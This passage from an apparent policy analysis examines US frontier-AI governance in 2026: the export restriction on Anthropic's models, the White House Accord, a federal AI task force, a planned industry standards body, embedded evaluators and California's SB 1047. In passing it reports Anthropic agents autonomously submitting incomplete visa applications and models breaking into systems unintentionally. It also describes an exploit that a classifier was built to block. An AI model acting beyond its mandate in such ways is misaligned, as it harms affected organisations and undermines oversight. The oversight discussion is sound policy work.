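A US official confirmed the letter's origin by the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the public could not read its text until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) released a congressional letter to the department describing the order as apparently a significant new application of export controls. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

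Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when he let organisations on an approved list and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

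The export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, but the public was without Fable 5 for 19 days, until 1 July, so reports give the length of the shutdown as either 18 or 19 days. The approved organisations had permission to use Mythos 5 again after 14 days.

Anthropic says the danger was minor. It tried the Amazon team's exploit on eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the loss of Fable 5 barely hindered attackers but hurt ordinary customers a great deal. According to Axios, the administration complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Both accounts could be true, since a company can respond badly to a minor finding. Outsiders cannot judge, because Lutnick did not specify the "diversion risks" (the chance that a controlled product reaches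 the wrong user) he cited in his letter of 26 June.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that, by its own measurements, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described CAISI's view fairly, the Commerce Department's specialists thought well of the safeguards their department had acted against, though CAISI's own account would be better evidence.

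The voluntary tests also gave Anthropic little protection from government action. The company had let the government test Fable 5 before release, but three days later the government acted against the model on the basis of another company's finding.

### Export controls as a stop order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly, for example to stop chip-making equipment from reaching certain buyers in China. But no earlier letter had been as broad as the one to Anthropic.

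The letter cited one provision on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, and another that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, finds both a poor fit. A rule about the intelligence services of certain countries does not obviously justify restricting every foreign national, and Lutnick did not say which military use he had in mind.

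A more basic problem is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Under American export rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California has exported it to that person's home country. But the department has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

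The department could reply that access reveals more about a model than it seems to. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. This method is known as distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of using it. The essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on releases inside the country exempt the running version. This is a good argument, but no court had ruled on it when the essay appeared, and the controls ended a week after the lawsuit, which may have left little for a court to decide.

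The government's position is stronger for people who work directly with a model's weights, because giving someone the weights probably does release the technology. A letter that restricted only access to weights could bar a developer's foreign engineers from a model they were still training, long before the model was released. Such a letter would be easier to defend in court than the one Lutnick sent, and it could disrupt development more than losing some customers would.

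The procedure was minimal. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic got no hearing beforehand and no list of steps that would end the restriction. The company complained that the negotiations had no rules, protocol or playbook, according to TechCentral's report on the industry's later proposals.

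Executive Order 14409 could not help Anthropic, because a developer cannot cite the order's voluntary review, or its 30-day limit, as a defence against an export restriction. Section 3(c) limits only the order's own provisions on frontier models, and section 5 preserves the powers departments already have by law. The order also creates no right that a company can enforce against the government.

### GPT-5.6, and what the government got in return

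The government's intervention with OpenAI was milder. It asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. De Mooy reports that this restricted release lasted two weeks, and Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable. None of these accounts mentions a licence requirement or a threat of penalties.

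OpenAI still complied with the request. De Mooy thinks developers in this period probably calculated that resisting would harm them more than complying, and the fate of Fable 5 had made that harm easy to imagine. OpenAI may also have had its own safety reasons, as it later did for Astra's staged release. But by waiting for a review it regarded as unsustainable, OpenAI came close to treating the government's permission as necessary.

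Anthropic made lasting concessions. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls came after the company agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. On the same day, Anthropic announced that it would give officials earlier access to models and safeguards, assign its own staff to help them, and set aside significant computing power for their tests. It said these promises partly continued earlier work, so the shutdown does not explain all of them. Even so, the restriction lasted less than three weeks and ended with the government getting more access than the voluntary agreements had provided.

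In Anthropic's case, the government claimed a legal power, though the claim was doubtful enough that a court might have rejected it. The government appears to have only made a request to OpenAI, but the request put more pressure on the company because OpenAI had just seen the government use that power.

Administration officials present their policy as the opposite of regulation. In his order, Trump describes advanced AI as a source of national strength that also raises security concerns, and blames the previous administration for excessive bureaucracy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as one of a series of measures against burdensome rules. In September the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’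 executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, said there would "not be an FDA for AI", meaning no agency that approves models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

This approach has some advantages. Restricting two models for 18 days burdens the industry less than a permanent licensing system would, and the government can act within days on a danger that no rule anticipated. If the Amazon report had revealed a serious new ability, acting quickly would have mattered more than following procedure.

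The R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, drew the opposite lesson. It warned that the export order had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company that became inconvenient, TechCentral reported. Anthropic had particular reason to worry, because the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February. Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. The department could have ended the speculation by publishing its reasons, but the letters that became public do not include them.

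Anthropic did not object to a blocking power as such. It said the government should be able to stop unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". De Mooy asks for similar protections in the voluntary review:

- a maximum length, after which the developer may release the model
- written reasons for any restriction
- an appeal to another part of government

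Just Security adds what I think is the most important criticism, that without broader safety rules the Commerce Department may have only one-off private directives to use. The administration wanted to avoid a licensing system but ended up imposing a licence on one company, with fewer safeguards than a licensing law would normally contain.

### The Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies promise four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the results. The monitoring is meant to cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and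 models that break into computer systems without anyone intending it.

These promises apply to training as well as deployment, so the Accord has a wider scope than Executive Order 14409, but it has much less power behind it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review found that it has no penalties, no agency to supervise compliance and no government certification. The companies choose and pay their auditors, who do not have to meet any stated standard of independence or publish their findings. The Accord says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

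Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the accord with the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained from similar companies in 2023. The law firm also sees a possible antitrust problem, because the companies have agreed to meet regularly and set standards together, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Antitrust law could therefore make even voluntary shared oversight legally risky.

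The administration set the first dates when its officials met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes most of the White House statement. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reproduces more of the statement's wording on technical controls.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to | Date |
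|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may have to begin without an agreed measure of what the controls should achieve. A company can also meet all the December dates without changing how it trains or tests a model, since forming a team, hiring an auditor and announcing a roadmap require no technical result. Still, the dates make it possible to see whether a company has done what it promised.

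### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. All four report to the President and his chief of staff, according to RTTNews' *Trump Announces Task Force To Oversee AI Policy* (2026).

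The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the Accord, and Michael is building a system through which developers will warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

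Its leaders told the companies that week that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. One reason for the warning was that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials had told Anthropic immediately to help the affected organisations and prevent a repetition, according to MeriTalk (2026). He described the government as "the cop on the beat" and rejected the idea that a company could escape responsibility because its system had acted autonomously.

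For now, the Force has no new law to enforce. According to the White House's account of the first meeting, which Stan takes from Bloomberg, the Force discussed no new laws or rules. MeriTalk reports that it is considering mandatory reporting, but its public demand included no definition of an incident, no deadline in hours or days, and no penalty. A company that told Washington about an incident as late as OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach would anger the Force, but would not miss a deadline.

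Its members have stronger powers in their other jobs. The FTC has often treated a broken public promise as deception of consumers, so Ferguson might try to act against a company that advertised its compliance with the Accord but ignored the Accord's terms. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to act as the department's contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force is also instructed to support AI innovation without burdensome regulation. Neither an FTC action nor a Justice Department case would let officials stop a training run merely because they thought it was dangerous.

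### Whether release now requires approval

Some critics say that an American developer can no longer release a frontier model without the government's approval, whether or not the law requires it. The table lists the government's formal powers.

| | Review under Executive Order 14409 | Export restriction | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the government do? | Test a model's hacking ability and help choose its first outside users | Require a licence before any foreign national has access | Discuss progress with the companies and agree on dates |
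| How early does it reach? | During development if the developer asks, otherwise shortly before trusted partners get the model | Arguably as soon as the weights exist | From training onwards |
| What does its authority rest on? | Consent | Export control law, on a disputed reading | Consent |
| What happens on refusal? | The order provides no penalty | Criminal and civil penalties | The Accord provides no penalty |

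No American statute or order makes approval a condition of releasing a model, so the claim is false as a description of the law. In September, Washington reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, which suggests that early access for the government had become routine. But testing can be routine even if developers remain free to release a model whatever the testers find. No public account shows that OpenAI needed the administration's permission to release Astra.

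The government does seem to decide, or at least heavily influence, who may use the models with the greatest hacking ability, and there is better evidence for this narrower claim. Lutnick's approved list determined who could return to Mythos 5 in June, and only vetted partners had early access to GPT-5.6. De Mooy counted about 100 organisations with access in early August and found no published criteria for choosing them. Most organisations that might want to use these models for defence, such as smaller companies and universities, have no obvious way to apply.

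A developer that released a model with unusual cyber capabilities over the government's objections would take a considerable risk, because the government could send another letter on a Friday evening and the developer would have no published standard to show that the letter was wrong. The government's agreement is therefore close to a practical requirement for the few companies with such models, though there is little sign of one for other models. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check how many models officials have reviewed, how long the reviews took or whether a developer ever released a model against their advice. De Mooy's proposal to publish yearly figures on these points would settle much of the argument with little loss of secrecy.

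Bills in Congress would put approval into law, and the Treasury has proposed a private regulator under government supervision. The industry wants a standards body whose tests would make government action more predictable. But as TechCentral points out, such a body would not take away the Commerce Department's export powers, and a determined administration could still act outside the agreed procedure.

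## The industry's planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to set common safety standards for frontier models. Common standards are appealing after the Fable 5 shutdown, when the Commerce Secretary restricted a model without pointing to any published test it had failed. If developers and officials accepted the same tests, a company could at least predict what might get its model restricted.

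The three companies are modelling SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its members. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Under current plans, SAFA would have no public supervisor, which greatly weakens the comparison.

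The industry already has an association for shared functions, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Its members compare testing methods and publish guidance, and in 2025 they agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum cannot inspect or penalise a member. A second body is worth founding only if it can do more, such as test models itself or say publicly that a company has failed to meet its standards.

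### From a release gate to voluntary standards

Google made the first proposal, for a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, in June 2026. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body with US government backing. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the review to be released. The plan also provided for a coordinated slowdown. Hassabis's body would therefore start with shared functions and move openly towards powers over development.

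Hassabis wanted the industry to pay for most of it because testing on this scale needs highly paid specialists and a lot of compute, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry doubt that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, has the money or expertise to examine the newest models properly. Hassabis left the new body's legal form open, and it could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA.

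The Treasury backed a version that would report to the SEC. The SEC has supervised private regulators for decades but has no special knowledge of AI, so it could more easily judge whether the body treated companies fairly than whether the body had understood a model. The SEC's authority over FINRA comes from a securities statute, and a president cannot extend it to AI developers by executive order. Unless Congress acted, the arrangement would probably have depended on the companies' consent.

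The three companies were already discussing a joint body before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for the industry to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled because too few officials in the administration backed a draft executive order, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan, reports that by 24 September the companies had decided to go ahead without government.

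SAFA's remaining role is modest. It would write standards for pre-release testing, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. ETV Bharat reports that SAFA would also turn the three companies' public safety promises into practical benchmarks and help developers with their tests. The founders have not decided whether SAFA should assess models itself. The plan no longer appears to include the release gate, the coordinated slowdown or the public supervisor.

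The companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, about becoming chief executive. He had promised that there would be no FDA for AI, so he would fit a body with no approval role. They also approached Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden.

As of December 2026, SAFA is still best described as a plan. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic, and the companies reportedly aimed to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. One news aggregator has described SAFA as already launched, but without confirmation from any of the three companies.

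Under the White House Accord, SAFA's three founders must hire outside auditors by 31 December. Even if SAFA opens on schedule in early 2027, it will begin certifying auditors after its founders have chosen theirs, and it may hesitate to reject a firm that all three already use.

### How FINRA gets its members to obey

FINRA's power rests on an American law that requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one. Congress created this system in 1938 because the SEC was too small to police thousands of brokers, and brokers policing themselves had reason to be lenient. About 3,200 firms now belong and fund FINRA through fees, but its board must have more governors from outside the industry than from within it.

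FINRA writes detailed rules on matters like how brokers may advertise and what records they must keep. It must submit each proposed rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment. Most of the important rules take effect only if the SEC approves them, and the SEC can change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

FINRA's rules require member brokers and their staff to produce documents and give testimony. Refusing is itself an offence, and FINRA can suspend the firm for it after a written warning. For other breaches, FINRA's enforcement staff bring a case before a panel, usually made up of a professional hearing officer and two people with industry experience. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, which can then appeal to a second FINRA body, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

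Expulsion from FINRA is a severe penalty because the law bars non-member firms from dealing with the public. The SEC in turn inspects FINRA and can censure it, remove its officers or withdraw its registration.

The same four questions can be put to FINRA, to Hassabis's July proposal and to SAFA.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may it do? | Write rules, inspect, fine, suspend and expel | Review models, and later decide on release | Set standards and certify auditors, and perhaps test models |
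| How early does it reach? | Throughout a firm's business | Up to 30 days before release, or earlier in a slowdown | Mainly before release |
| What does its authority rest on? | A statute, under SEC supervision | Government backing, in a form still open | Its members' consent |
| What happens on refusal? | Loss of the right to deal with the public | Nothing at first, later no release | No announced penalty |

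### Refusing a body that has no supervisor

The founders have not said how SAFA would enforce its standards. Without a statute, a developer that SAFA expelled could continue training and selling models. It would lose the benefits of membership and perhaps some of its reputation.

The prisoner's dilemma used earlier roughly illustrates the difference. In it, a penalty F with a chance of detection d deters a developer only if d × F is greater than 1. Suppose expulsion is a penalty of 50 for a broker, because it loses its whole business. The threat of expulsion then deters the broker if the chance of detection is above 2%. If losing SAFA membership is a penalty of 0.5 for a developer, the threat fails even when detection is certain.

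Insurers and large customers could make membership more valuable by refusing to deal with non-members. Its value might then rise to 4, and SAFA would need to catch just over one breach in four. The insurer NEIL used this kind of pressure when it made access to INPO's evaluations a condition of cover. But if every customer demanded SAFA's certificate, developers would in practice need SAFA's approval to release a model. Nobody outside the three companies would have voted for that requirement, and a developer that SAFA treated unfairly would have no equivalent of the SEC to appeal to.

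SAFA could also bind its members by contract. They could agree to inspections, fines and arbitration, and to give a year's notice before resigning, so that a company could not leave as soon as it received a bad result. A court would enforce such a contract if it were reasonable. The contract would make SAFA more like FINRA for companies that signed, but it could not force other companies to join, and the founders would have to write penalties that might apply to themselves.

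Like SAFA, INPO had no legal powers, but Philadelphia Electric knew that the NRC could close the plant. A private body working alone also lacks that backing. SAFA could report a dangerous model to the government, and the Commerce Department might respond with another export restriction. That threat would be real but unpredictable, and the companies wanted SAFA to help them avoid unpredictable government action.

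### Evaluators inside the companies

Part of this work has begun without SAFA, through the employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators in September. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, observes model development, talks to staff and checks whether the company keeps its safety promises.

The best argument for this comes from the events of the summer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a model's final version shortly before release, and that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which hopes to do this work itself, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider who sees only the model can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers every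 copy in use, or what its staff do when the monitoring detects something.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted content.

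METR bargained for these terms. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The problem is partly real, because the details of how a company trained a model can be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of the model's risks.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

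- evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish
- those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge
- those in the third, so far only METR, have employee-like access and similar rights to publish

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A reader who sees "independently evaluated" on a report would need to know the evaluator's tier.

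How evaluators are paid is a separate problem. METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations and public money, including some from AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will also evaluate Anthropic's models, but Accenture is a paid supplier. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic concedes in the same announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It would prefer pooled or government funding, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

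SAFA could help here with very little power. Its members could pay into a common fund, and SAFA could choose the evaluators and assign them to companies. Evaluators would then have less reason to please the companies they examined. SAFA could also set a minimum level of access and a deadline for publication, so that companies did not renegotiate both with every evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess, and SAFA could easily start with that rule. The common fund would still depend on the companies, but no single company could punish a critical report by taking its business elsewhere.

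Oversight that depends on companies' consent has limits. OpenAI had not presented its own plan for embedded evaluators by mid-October. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi credits both companies with letting evaluators in but argues that they have not delivered the full access they promised, since even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. An embedded evaluator can only observe and publish, while the engineers at Peach Bottom could also go to a regulator.

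### What the companies want

Amodei does not think private standards are enough. In an essay of June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. That slowness is a good reason to begin with voluntary measures, but his own proposals increasingly depend on legislation. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law:

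- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits on AI systems that improve AI
- a pace of development that safety work can match

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and that the government could block a model that independent tests showed to be unsafe. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one. These powers are comprehensive because they cover training and internal deployment. Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

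In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei also says that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law. Given his positions, SAFA could be at most a first stage or a technical adviser to a public agency.

OpenAI is helping to create SAFA, but its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has also asked the US government for formal standards and a regulator. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in a memo of 30 November for shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's. Under their proposal, companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Someone would have to define those thresholds, judge the proof and refuse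 to let a company proceed if it failed, but the plans for SAFA do not yet provide for such a refusal.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and says each company should take responsibility for its own products. But Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the Accord, so it accepts joint work and public promises as long as no common body judges its models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia similarly calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve. If Meta stays outside, SAFA will write standards mainly for the three companies that already say they want them.

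The Canadian developer Cohere objects for a different reason. In September its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write them and whose interests they would protect. In November Cohere joined Anthropic, OpenAI and seven other companies, though not Google or Meta, in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security", as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports. The signatories promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, though it is unclear how anyone would enforce this. Six governments also signed, so Cohere can evidently accept common commitments when its largest rivals are not the only authors.

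### Capture by the founders

A standards body that three leading companies found, fund and staff could write standards that suit them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, has called Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture". He argues that a large laboratory can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but a start-up with a small custom model cannot. If an evaluation programme cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 40% for one that takes in $50 million.

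The usual reply is to exempt companies below a compute or revenue threshold. This answers Sacks's example fairly well but not completely, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. His objection has less force against SAFA, which a start-up could decline to join. It would regain its force if customers or insurers began to require membership, and SAFA needs some pressure of that kind to work.

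Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, sees a commercial motive. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he says that the companies genuinely hold many of their views on safety, but that their market positions are vulnerable. A Mozilla report in September estimated that freely downloadable models were a little over four months behind the leading closed ones. Standards that assume a developer keeps control of its model after release would be easy for OpenAI to meet and nearly impossible for a company that publishes its weights. Such standards could be justified, since nobody can recall a published model, but they would also remove competitors, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason led to their adoption.

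A 1980 vote on electrical wiring shows how this can happen. The National Fire Protection Association, whose model code many American states adopt as law, was about to approve plastic conduit for the wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later held that the leading steel company could not escape antitrust liability by describing its campaign as an attempt to influence government. The steel makers had followed the association's voting rules, so the rules themselves were inadequate.

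SAFA's founders could reduce the risk by giving outsiders most of the seats on its board, as FINRA does, and publishing the reasons for each standard. Smaller developers and makers of open models would need votes as well as a chance to comment. The founders could do all this without a statute, but they would have to give up control of a body they were paying for. FINRA's members accept a similar loss of control because they are required to belong.

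### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Antitrust law is a more immediate problem for a private body than for a public one. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of shared technical standards against the harm to competition, and usually allow them. Shared tests and incident reports should therefore be fairly safe, as long as companies don't use the meetings to discuss prices, customers or release dates.

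An agreement to slow development is much riskier, because competitors would be agreeing to offer less, or to offer it later. Safety may not be a defence. In the 1970s a national society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. It held that an association may not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Lawyers for AI companies could distinguish the case by pointing out that a delay gives companies time to test for a particular danger, but the ruling is still a problem for Hassabis's coordinated slowdown.

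Each company can still slow down without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic, for example, postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A delay by one company does not end the race, because its competitors can carry on.

Public supervision would help considerably in defending SAFA against antitrust suits. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their direct telephone and teletype lines to two Texas securities dealers without telling the dealers why. The securities laws gave the SEC no power to review the exchange's decision, so the court saw no reason to exempt it from antitrust law. In 1975 the court did exempt the exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC had the power to supervise them and was using it. SAFA's founders lost this possible protection when they dropped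 the SEC. If SAFA expelled a competitor for failing a test, the competitor could sue, and the founders would have to defend the expulsion as a private agreement among its rivals.

A 2004 law partly reduces the antitrust risk by sparing qualifying standards organisations the triple damages that plaintiffs can normally claim, but it does not protect the participating companies. To qualify, an organisation also needs openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, which a group of three large developers would struggle to show. The companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a particular plan, but a favourable answer would not bind private plaintiffs, some of whom have already sued over an alleged slowdown. A statutory waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would avoid most of these difficulties, because companies that obey the same law have not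 made an agreement with one another.

### How much public power a private body may hold

If Congress gave SAFA legal powers, the arrangement would face the opposite objection, that the Constitution does not allow private parties to govern others. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for the rest. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission approved or changed them. Broadly, a private body may still propose and assist, provided that a public agency makes the final decision.

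Alpine Securities, a small broker in Salt Lake City, used this principle against FINRA. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion for violations that included misusing customers' money and charging them unreasonable fees, and told it to stop the violations immediately. Alpine appealed, which suspended the expulsion. FINRA then accused Alpine of ignoring the order to stop and began a faster procedure, under which an expulsion would take effect before the SEC reviewed it. Alpine argued in court that FINRA was exercising government power without proper government control.

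In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington let FINRA's case against Alpine continue but barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to request a review had passed. Because the law makes membership compulsory, an expelled broker would probably go out of business before the SEC could help it. The court therefore thought Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body could not make such a decision alone, even temporarily. The ruling was preliminary, and the court did not find FINRA as a whole unconstitutional. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

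SAFA could not violate this principle in its planned form, because it would have no public power to misuse, and developers can ignore it. The ruling matters for anyone who wants to restore Hassabis's release gate by statute. A developer whose frontier model was blocked for two months could lose its lead over competitors, and a successful appeal afterwards would not restore it. A court might well treat such a block like Alpine's expulsion and require a public agency to review it before it took effect. To be useful, the agency would have to decide within days, so it would need its own engineers who could judge the model.

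## California, New York and Illinois: from shutdown rules to reporting duties

State legislatures can bind developers that would never join a voluntary body. California's legislature matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. It passed two bills on frontier models, both written by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 1047 would have set conditions before training began and required developers to be able to shut a model down, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report information.

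### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, according to the text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. The developer would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. It would have had to write a safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions under which it would shut the model down.

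The developer would then have had to assess the model before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the developer could have done neither. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This was the strongest rule in the bill, but it did not require an official to approve the release or use. The company would have judged the risk itself. An Attorney General who disagreed could have asked a court for an injunction, but no agency could have issued a stop order itself.

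Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of any customer who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to shut down that customer's work.

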